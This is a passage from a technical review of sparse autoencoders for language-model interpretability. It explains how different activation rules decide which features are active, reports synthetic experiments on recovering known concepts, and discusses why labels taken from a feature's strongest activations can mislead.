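Here gᵢ and aᵢ are separate biases and sᵢ is a positive scaling factor. The L1 penalty applies to the gate's score, so it does not directly shrink the coefficient. A zero coefficient usually means the gate is closed, although an open gate also gives zero if the second score is not positive. For example, with wᵢ = d₂, gᵢ = −0.9, sᵢ = 1 and aᵢ = 0, the vector x = d₁ gives feature 2 a coefficient of 0 instead of 0.8, because 0.8 is less than the 0.9 needed to open the gate.

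Since both parts use the same row, the gate amounts to a threshold of aᵢ − sᵢgᵢ on the second score. Their other design, JumpReLU, writes the threshold directly:

coefficient = wᵢ · x + cᵢ if this score is at least θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Training sets a separate threshold θᵢ for each feature. A coefficient of zero means that the feature's score fell below θᵢ, though the score may well have been positive. If θᵢ is 0.9, a score of 0.5 gives a coefficient of zero, so the observed coefficients can have a gap between zero and the smallest positive value even when the scores have no such gap.

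Zhu and colleagues derive this rule from a penalty of λ for each active feature. Keeping a score u adds λ to the penalty, while replacing it with zero adds u²/2 to the error, so the encoder should keep u if it is at least √(2λ). This calculation treats each feature separately, which is correct if the atoms are perpendicular but leaves out their overlap if they aren't. For λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.45, and both copied-row scores for d₁ (1 and 0.8) exceed it.

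A threshold of 0.9 would separate these two scores and return the exact code, but only when the input's strength is near 1. For 0.5d₁ the scores are 0.5 and 0.4, so neither feature would be active, and for 1.2d₁ they are 1.2 and 0.96, so both would be.

### Competition: TopK and BatchTopK

TopK replaces the threshold with a ranking. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed it in 2013, and Leo Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each activation vector and sets the others to zero, along with any negative scores among the k. This is equivalent to using the kth-highest score as a threshold, so the threshold changes with every input and depends on the other features.

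A TopK zero can therefore mean that the score was negative, or that it was positive but at least k other features scored higher. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls the second case rank interference and gives an example with k = 2. Three features have scores of 1, x + 2 and 2 − x, where x is a single number. Feature 1 has the same score for every x, but it is active at x = −2 and x = 2 and inactive at x = 0, because the other two features both score 2 there.

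With copied rows and no biases, TopK with k = 1 gives the exact code for d₁ at any strength, because feature 1 always has the higher score. With a bias of −0.1, it would give 0.9 instead of 1. But k has to match the number of features in the input. For d₁ + 0.5d₂, the scores are 1.4 and 1.3, and k = 1 discards the second. For d₁ alone, k = 2 would keep both scores and give feature 2 a false coefficient of 0.8.

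| Encoder and rule | Code for d₁ | Code for 0.5d₁ | Code for d₁ + 0.5d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True amounts | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Copied rows, ReLU, bias −0.1 | (0.9, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.3) | (1.3, 1.2) |
| Copied rows, JumpReLU, threshold 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.4, 1.3) |
| Copied rows, TopK with k = 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
| Rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3), ReLU | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) |

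Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced BatchTopK in 2024. During training, it keeps the nk highest positive scores in a batch of n activation vectors, so one vector can have more than k active features and another fewer. A positive score is set to zero if nk other scores in the batch are higher, even if those scores come from unrelated text. Suppose a batch consists of d₁ and 0.5d₁, with copied rows and k = 1. The two highest scores, 1 and 0.8, both belong to d₁, so 0.5d₁ gets no active features. If the second vector is 2d₁ instead, its scores of 2 and 1.6 are the two highest, and d₁ gets none.

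After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold, because a token's code would be hard to interpret if it depended on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is estimated as the average of the lowest positive coefficient in each batch. BatchTopK then works like JumpReLU with one threshold for all features, and a zero means the feature's score was below that threshold.

### Scores that hardly depend on the input

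A feature can also be active or inactive for reasons unrelated to what the input contains. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the score at the start of training, when the biases are zero, into two parts:

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation vector. The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one number in the activation vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large number adds 10 to the score, enough to keep a ReLU feature active on practically every input. A weight of −0.01 subtracts 10 and makes the feature dead.

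Simon and colleagues measure the problem by the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation vector. They derive that the share of features whose score is negative on every one of 100,000 samples is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For γ = 15, roughly the value they found in the protein model AlphaFold3, this share is 39%, and it can never exceed 50%. TopK can leave many more features dead because the same k features may have the highest scores on every input. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, up to 99.2% could be dead.

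Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that were dead because of negative scores, and 0.89 with the share that were dead under TopK. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean from every activation vector cut the share of dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5%, which is good evidence that the offset was the cause. Training can revive dead features as the bias approaches the mean, but at high γ most were still dead after two million steps. Language models were less affected, and Simon and colleagues could train an autoencoder with no dead features for every one they tested.

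### Activation regions and receptive fields

Under ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, the reconstruction is an affine function of x (a linear map plus a constant) once the active set S is fixed. It equals b plus the sum of (wᵢ · x + cᵢ)dᵢ over the features i in S. Hindupur and colleagues use this to divide activation space into regions, one for each active set that can occur. The affine function stays the same within a region, and at least one feature switches on or off at the region's border.

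With ReLU, the encoder rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) divide the plane into four regions. Between the directions of d₁ and d₂, both features are active and the reconstruction equals x. Where only feature 1 is active, every reconstruction is a multiple of d₁, so (1, −0.3) is reconstructed as (1.4, 0). Where only feature 2 is active, every reconstruction is a multiple of d₂. Where neither is active, the reconstruction is zero. Even this ideal encoder is therefore exact only for non-negative combinations of d₁ and d₂.

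Some combinations of features have no region. Three ReLU features in a plane have three boundary lines, which make at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight possible active sets never occurs. If two features are never active together, the reason may be the encoder's geometry rather than an incompatibility between their concepts.

A feature's receptive field is the set of activation vectors for which it is active, which is the union of the regions whose active sets include it. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK without biases, it is a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin, because multiplying x by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number and doesn't change their ranking, so only the direction of x matters. A TopK receptive field can also have separate pieces. In the rank interference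 example, feature 1 is inactive between x = −1 and x = 1 but active further out on both sides.

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, identify the TopK regions as power diagrams. A power diagram assigns each point x to the centre μᵢ with the smallest value of ‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ, where the weight αᵢ enlarges or shrinks that centre's cell. If all weights are equal, each point simply goes to its nearest centre. To see the connection for k = 1, let the centres be the encoder rows and set αᵢ = 2cᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². Then

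‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every feature, so the feature with the highest score has the smallest weighted distance. For larger k, each cell contains the inputs that have the same k nearest features by weighted distance. This result covers only the ranking step. If some of the k highest scores are negative, setting them to zero divides the cells further.

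With ReLU, the reconstruction changes continuously across borders, because a coefficient reaches zero before its feature switches off. Budd and colleagues note that the other rules cause jumps. With copied rows and k = 1, both scores for (3, 1) are 3, so a tiny step across the border there can move the reconstruction from near (3, 0) to near (2.4, 1.8). A rewording that barely changes the activation vector can therefore replace one active feature with another.

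They also compare the autoencoder with the most accurate piecewise affine alternative, which would fit separate directions to the data in each region. It would reconstruct the data better, but coefficient 7 in one region would be unrelated to coefficient 7 in another. A sparse autoencoder uses the same dictionary in every region, and without that, giving a feature a single label would be of little use.

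### What each rule assumes about concepts

A feature can match a concept perfectly only if its receptive field contains every activation vector with the concept and no others. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU rely on a flat boundary between each concept and everything else. TopK relies on concepts differing in direction and, because k is fixed, on each concept needing the same number of active features.

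To test the first assumption, they generated six clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin, so a straight line could separate an outer cluster from the others but not an inner one. They scored features by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK performed similarly on both, though not especially well on either. With more active features, it achieved a very low reconstruction error by using two features as perpendicular axes for all the data, which reproduces every point but does not distinguish the clusters.

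To test the second assumption, the researchers placed five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each spanning a different number of dimensions, from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

These experiments treat concepts as mutually exclusive clusters, which suits the parts of speech better than properties that combine freely, such as "in French" and "about Paris". Hindupur and colleagues say their argument extends to overlapping concepts, but they did not test this. Their own design, SpaDE, also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts. It scores each feature by the distance from x to a learned point, and it reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane.

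Several half-spaces can together enclose a region that no single half-space isolates, so a concept in that region may correspond to several features being active at once. *A Geometric View* reports this for a synthetic cluster surrounded by others. The best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.405, and requiring seven features to be active together raised it to 0.887. With TopK, requiring three features raised the F1 from 0.441 to 0.958. On ten image classes and five levels of review rating, the best ReLU score came from a combination of features for 13 of the 15 concepts. But for 12 of the 15, the best score across ReLU and TopK came from a single TopK feature, whose receptive field depends on the features it competes with as well as its own encoder row.

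### Negative scores and two-sided features

All five rules set negative scores to zero, so a feature is zero in the code both when the vector points away from its encoder row and when the vector almost activates it. A standard autoencoder therefore needs two features to represent a pair of opposites along one line, such as male and female. Zhu and colleagues point out that it otherwise loses one end of the line.

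Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. When a coefficient is negative, the feature subtracts its direction from the reconstruction. *KATE* (2017), a text autoencoder, had already selected both the strongest positive and the strongest negative activations. Zhu and colleagues show one AbsTopK feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. In an AbsTopK code, "inactive" has to mean exactly zero, and a negative coefficient may be evidence for a separate concept.

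AbsTopK has been compared with TopK and JumpReLU on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. It usually had the lowest reconstruction error. Across six tests of feature quality, it had the highest score in 40 of 48 comparisons and tied in one more. It led at all eight layers on the two tests that remove selected features and check whether this impairs only the intended concept. When features were used to steer the two larger models, AbsTopK beat the other autoencoders on the safety benchmark HarmBench at all four layers tested. Difference-in-means, which computes a direction from labelled examples, did slightly better than AbsTopK at three of those layers.

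An AbsTopK feature is equivalent to a pair of TopK features with opposite encoder rows, biases and decoder directions. All the autoencoders in the comparison had the same number of features, so AbsTopK had twice as many directions available. This may explain some of its advantage, and a TopK autoencoder with twice as many features would have been a useful control.

The training loss also does not require the two ends of a feature to represent opposites. Shi and colleagues stored two independent concepts in a single number, with opposite signs. A two-sided feature could reproduce that number perfectly, but a value of zero could still mean either that both concepts are absent or that both are present and cancel out.

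## Whether the active set matches the true one in experiments with known ingredients

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real activation vector contains, so researchers cannot check its active set against the true one. They can avoid this problem by making the vectors themselves. They choose a dictionary, decide which concepts each vector contains and how strongly, and add up the corresponding directions. They then train an autoencoder on the vectors alone and compare its codes with the true ones.

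### Scoring a code against the true one

The features of a trained autoencoder come in no particular order, so researchers have to match them to the concepts before scoring them. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they first correlate each feature's coefficient with each concept's true strength over many vectors. They then pair features with concepts one to one to maximize the sum of the absolute correlations. The MCC is the average absolute correlation over these pairs. It is 1 if the coefficients match the true strengths apart from order and scale.

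The MCC can be high even when the active sets are wrong. A feature whose coefficient is always 1 plus the concept's strength has a correlation of 1 with the concept, even though it is active on every vector. Support precision and recall measure the active set directly. Precision is the share of active features whose concepts are present, and recall is the share of present concepts whose features are active. If concepts 1, 2 and 3 are present and features 2, 3, 4 and 5 are active, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. Recall is also called sensitivity. Bricken and colleagues call precision specificity, although in statistics that word usually means the share of absent concepts whose features are inactive. In these experiments, the concepts present are known, and both measures are computed over the features of one vector.

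### What a single encoder pass cannot do

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step followed by ReLU cannot recover every sparse code when concepts outnumber dimensions, even if an exact search could. The difference between what the encoder and the exact search recover is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the work of solving the problem over all inputs instead of solving it afresh for each.

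The proof compares vectors that contain one concept with vectors that contain two. If only concept A is present, feature A's score must equal A's strength, and every other score must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes it. If A and B are both present, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for A alone and B alone, because the encoder's first step is linear. Feature A's score is A's strength plus whatever B contributes, so B must contribute exactly zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so each concept may affect only its own feature's score. With N concepts, the encoder would have to produce N linearly independent lists of scores from vectors with M dimensions, which is impossible if M is smaller than N.

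In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, copied rows gave the right active set for two equally strong concepts but halved their coefficients. With unequal strengths, the active set can be wrong too. Each concept adds −0.5 times its strength to the scores of the other two, so if the first concept has a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 0.3, the second gets a score of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and its feature is inactive. No other choice of encoder rows and biases would get every active set right. If at most two of the three concepts can be present, each one is present in every vector less than 120 degrees from its direction. These vectors fill a 240-degree sector, but a ReLU feature in a plane is active on one side of a straight line, so it can't match that sector.

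An encoder can still be right about most codes. O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier results by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019), which show that a single pass finds the correct active set with high probability if codes come from a random distribution and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. These results are consistent with the theorem, which only requires that the encoder fail on at least one code.

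By a rough calculation, the active set should match the true one less well as more concepts are present. If ten concepts with random directions in 512 dimensions are present at strength 1, and the encoder rows equal the atoms, the score of an absent concept varies around 0 with a standard deviation of √(10/512), or 0.14. The score of a present concept varies around 1 by slightly less. About one absent concept in 6,000 then exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so an autoencoder with 5,000 features would have about one false activation per vector. With 100 concepts present, the standard deviation rises to 0.44 and 13% of the absent concepts exceed the threshold, giving more than 600 false activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that reading 100 concepts out of a million would take about 20,000 dimensions with a purely linear method and 920 with an exact search.

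O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap, using 16 concepts in 8 dimensions with three present in each vector. In one experiment, they trained encoders directly on the true codes, without a dictionary, and adding a hidden layer of 1,024 units raised the MCC by about 0.1. In another, they gave every method the true dictionary, and optimising the code separately for each vector gave the highest MCC. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding beat the autoencoder by over 10%. The hidden layer helped slightly more with 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions.

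Some of the advantage of per-vector optimisation may come from the data. O'Neill and colleagues drew the true strengths from a standard normal distribution, so about half of them are negative, and a ReLU feature can't have a negative coefficient. Even a feature that matched a concept's positive strengths exactly and was zero otherwise would have a correlation of only 0.73 with the concept. Sparse coding without a sign restriction doesn't have this limit. The encoder with a hidden layer does, because its output also passes through a ReLU, so its advantage over the simple encoder is better evidence for the gap.

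### New combinations of familiar concepts

An encoder might do well on its training data by learning which concepts usually occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by withholding some combinations from training. Concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training vectors, and only with concepts from the second half in the test vectors. A classifier then had to predict from the code whether concept 1's strength was above 0.5.

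They compared autoencoders with FISTA, a faster version of the proximal gradient method, which searches for the best code for each vector. Given the true dictionary, FISTA had an MCC of at least 0.95 with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 concepts, and the classifier labeled about 97% of the new combinations correctly. The vectors therefore contained enough information to recover the codes.

Autoencoders did much worse, even on familiar combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of dimensions for 50, 100 and 200 concepts. Once there were enough dimensions, FISTA with the true dictionary jumped to nearly perfect recovery, while the autoencoders levelled off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5. More data did not help the autoencoders. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, the ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 with up to 100,000 training vectors, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45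 to below 0.1. A method that learns its own dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates improved from about 0.5 with 100 vectors to 0.98 with 1,000.

A smaller experiment used three concepts in a plane. The training vectors contained concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and the test vectors contained concepts 1 and 3. With an extra encoder layer, the autoencoder recovered the training pairs almost perfectly, but it assigned every test vector to one of those pairs. The resulting active set omits a concept that is present and can include concept 2, which is absent. Similarly, when a network reads an unusual text, a feature could be inactive because its concept appears with others it was not paired with in the autoencoder's training data.

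### Encoder or dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the dictionary. They kept the decoders of trained autoencoders and replaced the encoders with FISTA. The MCC was between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either the original encoders or FISTA, while the method that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The decoder vectors had roughly the right length but pointed in the wrong directions.

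The results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues and those of O'Neill and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the dictionaries differed. O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on a correct dictionary, where a better search can find the correct code. In the faulty dictionaries that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used for their comparison, even the best code uses the wrong directions.

The TopK results with 100 concepts support both explanations. The decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, so the dictionary was good. TopK also activated the right number of features, but only 49% of them were correct. When FISTA started from this dictionary, it reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations, and 0.94 after five rounds of dictionary updates. The encoder probably caused most of the errors in the active set here.

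With 5,000 concepts, the dictionaries were too poor for this to matter. The average cosine similarity was about 0.2 to 0.35, and the method that learned its own dictionary with FISTA did no better. Ten concepts were present in each vector:

| Autoencoder | Active features | Precision | Correct features per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.009 | about 1 |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.005 | about 1.5 |
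| TopK | about 10 | 0.03 | about 0.3 |

Random guessing would give a precision of 0.002, so the active sets carried some information. But nearly every active feature was a false positive, and the features for most of the concepts present were inactive. Replacing the encoder with FISTA, when its penalty was well chosen, raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true dictionary.

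The training settings may also have contributed to the poor match. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a sparsity weight of only 0.0001, and in some experiments the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had about 90% of their features active, with a precision of about 0.1. Autoencoders for language models usually activate a far smaller share of their features.

### How the sparsity setting changes what features mean

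*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low changes the concepts that features represent. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between sparser codes and more accurate reconstructions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five concepts whose directions were perpendicular, so an encoder that copies the decoder is exact and there is no amortisation gap. Each concept was present in 40% of vectors, so a vector contained two on average, and concept 0 tended to occur together with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The features for concepts 1 to 4 each acquired a component of concept 0's direction. When concept 0 instead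 tended to be absent if the others were present, this component was negative.

With an L0 of 1.8, the code sometimes has to leave out a concept that is present. When it leaves out concept 0, a feature for concept 1 that also contains some of concept 0 supplies part of the missing vector. But that feature also adds some of concept 0 to the reconstructions of vectors that don't contain it. An active feature is therefore evidence for a mixture of concepts, and concept 0 can be present even when feature 0 is inactive.

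Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true directions. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture, and with 18, many features were correct but not all. At an L0 of 5, the true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one. Researchers commonly choose the autoencoder with the lowest error at a given L0, which here would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. Lowering L0 from a high value to 11 during training worked, but raising it from too low a value left many features wrong.

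In other experiments, a high K can do more damage than this. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test with 128 artificial concepts, which counted a concept as recovered if a feature's alignment with it reached 0.9. TopK recovered 126 concepts with K = 20 but only 30 with K = 50. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) introduces Group Bias Adaptation, which replaces the choice of K with assumptions about how often concepts occur. It gives each feature a target for how often it should be active and adjusts the feature's encoder bias to approach that target. Targets differ between groups of features, so that some groups suit common concepts and others suit rare ones. In the same test, this method recovered all 128 concepts when its targets covered the right range of frequencies, but only five when they did not.

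Too few features can cause the same mixing as too few active ones. *Feature Hedging* (2025), by Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, calls this hedging and attributes it to the squared error, which is lower when several concepts are reconstructed imperfectly than when one is reconstructed perfectly. Suppose one feature has to represent two concepts with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first concept is always present and the second accompanies it half the time, both at strength 1. A feature with the direction (1, 0) reconstructs half of the vectors exactly and has a squared error of 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.5. The best direction is about (0.85, 0.53), which has a squared error of 0.28 when the second concept is absent and 0.11 when it is present, for an average of 0.19. This feature is active on every vector and adds some of the second concept even when that concept is absent.

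If the concepts tend to exclude each other, *Feature Hedging* finds a negative component in the encoder instead. This component lowers the feature's score when the other concept is present, so the feature could be inactive even when its own concept is also present. Raising the L1 penalty does not remove the negative component, because that component does not make any additional features active. When the autoencoder had enough features for all the concepts, it learned the true ones despite the correlation.

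For a language model, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions as a guide, because features that mix the same concepts resemble each other. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and small sets of features were also best at detecting labelled concepts near that value. Many openly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100. However, the average is better for ruling out low values than for finding the best one, because it can be almost flat over a wide range of L0. A single L0 may also not suit every feature, since at 750 some Gemma features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

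### A benchmark with 16,384 concepts

Most of these experiments are small or leave out the dependencies between concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them present in each vector. Some concepts are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Of the concepts, 10,880 belong to trees in which a concept can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. Concepts with the same parent cannot be present together. The recommended autoencoder has fewer features (4,096) than there are concepts, because this is probably also true of autoencoders for language models.

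Each feature was matched to the concept with the most similar direction and scored by F1. The best autoencoder design averaged about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97. Nearly all the information about whether one of these concepts was present was therefore available from a single weighted sum of the vector's entries, but the autoencoders, which were trained without labels, did not find the best sums.

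Raising the L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so a positive coefficient became weaker evidence that a concept was present, and a zero became stronger evidence that it was absent. Making concept strengths more variable lowered F1 for every design, because a weak concept is hard to distinguish from interference from other concepts. A zero is therefore less reliable for weak concepts than the average score suggests. The average also covers only concepts that some feature matches. At least 12,288 of the 16,384 concepts have no feature of their own, so a zero on any feature gives little information about them.

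More accurate reconstruction did not reliably mean a more accurate active set here either. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the vector from each of several nested groups of features, had the best F1 but relatively poor reconstructions. The most accurate reconstructions came from an autoencoder that chooses its features by matching pursuit, and its F1 scores were low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, its reconstructions improved while its F1 fell. They infer that it used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the vectors without learning the concepts.

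*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data with additional autoencoders of known quality. One has the true directions and returns the true strengths, and another is a trained autoencoder with its decoder directions shuffled among the features. Shuffling doesn't change the set of directions, so a score that only compares directions with the true ones cannot detect it. F1 does detect it because each direction now belongs to a feature that is active on the wrong vectors.

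### From artificial vectors to real networks

The correct code for an artificial vector is the one that produced it, but a code for a language model's vector might describe it well and have nothing to do with how the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger sparse coding algorithms partly for this reason. A layer computes weighted sums of its input and then applies simple nonlinear steps, much like a ReLU encoder. If an algorithm needs a hundred iterations to extract a concept from a vector, the next layer may not be able to extract it.

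O'Neill and colleagues reply that a single linear step is too restrictive because activation vectors result from many rounds of computation. They trained three encoders on a layer of GPT-2 small and had GPT-4o describe 500 features from each. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the descriptions to predict which examples would activate the features. The median F1 was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and a locally competitive algorithm. So a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily make features harder to describe. But the test did not show that GPT-2 uses the features, and the descriptions were based on the strongest activations and may not fit weak ones. The matching pursuit result gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' caution, since the stronger encoder in that experiment fitted the vectors better but recovered the concepts less well.

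Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum test. Its vectors are built as sums of fixed directions, so an autoencoder that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a real network, whose vectors may not have that structure. This argument works only if the artificial data are no harder than real data in other ways. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many concepts a realistic benchmark should have, how much the directions should overlap or how strongly the concepts should be correlated. They set the overlap to match their estimate for a billion concepts in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If the model has far fewer, an autoencoder trained on it could produce more accurate active sets than the benchmark suggests. Real networks may also have properties that nobody has thought to simulate.

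The experiments with withheld combinations have no counterpart in real text yet, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds a known combination of concepts from training. They tested codes from their FISTA method on eight text classification datasets, none of which withholds such a combination. On Gemma-2-2B, the codes gave an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the activation vectors themselves.

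## What is in the text when a feature fires

Nobody knows the true code for a real activation vector, so researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the text where it fires. They run the network over a large collection of text, record the feature's coefficient at every token, and look for what the tokens with positive coefficients have in common. They then give the feature a label, such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge". How well the label fits depends a good deal on which of the tokens with positive coefficients they read.

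### Labels from the strongest examples

Most labels come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues, for example, present each feature with examples from its top 20 texts. If a feature is active on 100,000 tokens, the strongest token from each of 20 texts makes up 0.02% of its activations. All 20 tokens could come from passages about the same bridge, while most of the other 99,980 come from passages about travel in general. A label based on these 20 would describe the strongest activations correctly but be wrong about what a positive coefficient usually means.

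A small set of examples can also fit several labels. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. It might have represented Python typos, typos in general or programming errors, so they tested it on more inputs. The feature was active on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not on "turn rihgt" in English walking directions. It was also active on two errors that weren't typos, a division by zero and a function call with invalid input. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect that other features represent other kinds of error.

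Another feature was active on the function name "bar" if the program had defined the function to add two numbers, but not if the function multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" called a second function that did the adding. Someone who read only the highlighted words would see a list of arbitrary function names.

Hand-written inputs can rule out a wrong label, but they don't measure how often the concept is present when the feature is active on ordinary text. Researchers need a sample of activations at every strength to measure that.

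### Specificity from weak to strong activations

Bricken and colleagues measured this in 2023 for a few concepts that a program can recognise from characters alone. For Arabic script, they gave each token s a score of log(P(s | Arabic script)/P(s)), which is positive if the token is more common in Arabic text than in the data as a whole. They grouped the tokens where their Arabic feature was active by coefficient size, and counted how many in each group were Arabic. The last column below gives their percentages as odds, divided by the odds for an average token.

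| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Odds relative to an average token |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.13% | 1 |
| Feature barely active | 25% | about 260 |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | about 3,300 |
| Coefficient above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

A weak activation of a feature for a rare concept can be strong evidence for the concept and still leave it improbable. Even a barely positive coefficient on the Arabic feature multiplies the odds of Arabic script by about 260, but Arabic is so rare in the data that three out of four tokens with such a coefficient are something else.

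The measurement depends on how accurately the program recognises the concept. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, all ten randomly chosen examples with a coefficient above 6 were DNA, but the program did not recognise many examples with lower coefficients as DNA. It missed DNA containing spaces, punctuation or missing bases, so some of the apparent false activations may have been correct.

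No simple program can recognise references to neuroscience or tourist attractions, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another language model, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features. A grade of 3 meant that the label cleanly described the highlighted text. A 2 meant that the label was loosely related to that text or related to text near it, a 1 meant that it was vaguely related or related to more distant text, and a 0 meant that it was unrelated. The researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

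The strongest activations of all four features fitted their labels well, but the fit got worse as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included activations on similar bridges, other monuments and other tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure was strongly active on trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for a mechanical part.

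Both teams chose these features because they were easy to test. Templeton and colleagues also graded randomly chosen features, which were significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer. However, neurons are a low standard because they are typically polysemantic.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. It points out that when the bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. A program that reported a mention of the bridge whenever the coefficient was positive would usually be wrong, even though the label fits the strongest activations almost perfectly.

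Bricken and colleagues answer this kind of objection by weighting each activation by its coefficient. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 10 on 100 tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on 900 tokens about other things. Only 10% of its activations concern the bridge, but they account for 1,000 of the 1,450 total, or 69%. For the Arabic feature, most of the total likewise came from Arabic text. They justify the weighting on the grounds that, in their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is close to proportional to its coefficient, though they concede that there is no watertight argument for larger models.

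This is a good reason not to worry much about weak activations when asking what drives the network's output. But it doesn't help someone who reads the active features as a list of concepts, because every feature on the list counts once, whatever its coefficient.

### Why weak activations fit the label less well

Templeton and colleagues offer three main explanations. The network may use the size of the coefficient to represent its confidence that the concept is present. The feature may respond most to central examples of a concept and less to related ones. Or the autoencoder may separate concepts imperfectly, so that some weak activations are mistakes. (They add that the network's own directions may interfere with each other, and that a label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low strengths.)

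Each explanation gives a small coefficient a different meaning. If the coefficient represents confidence, the concept may be present. If it represents relatedness, the Golden Gate Bridge is absent but something similar is present, and the activation would be correct under a broader label. If it is an autoencoder error, the activation may not indicate anything about the text. For example, an encoder that copies the decoder can activate a feature just because its direction overlaps with that of another feature that is present.

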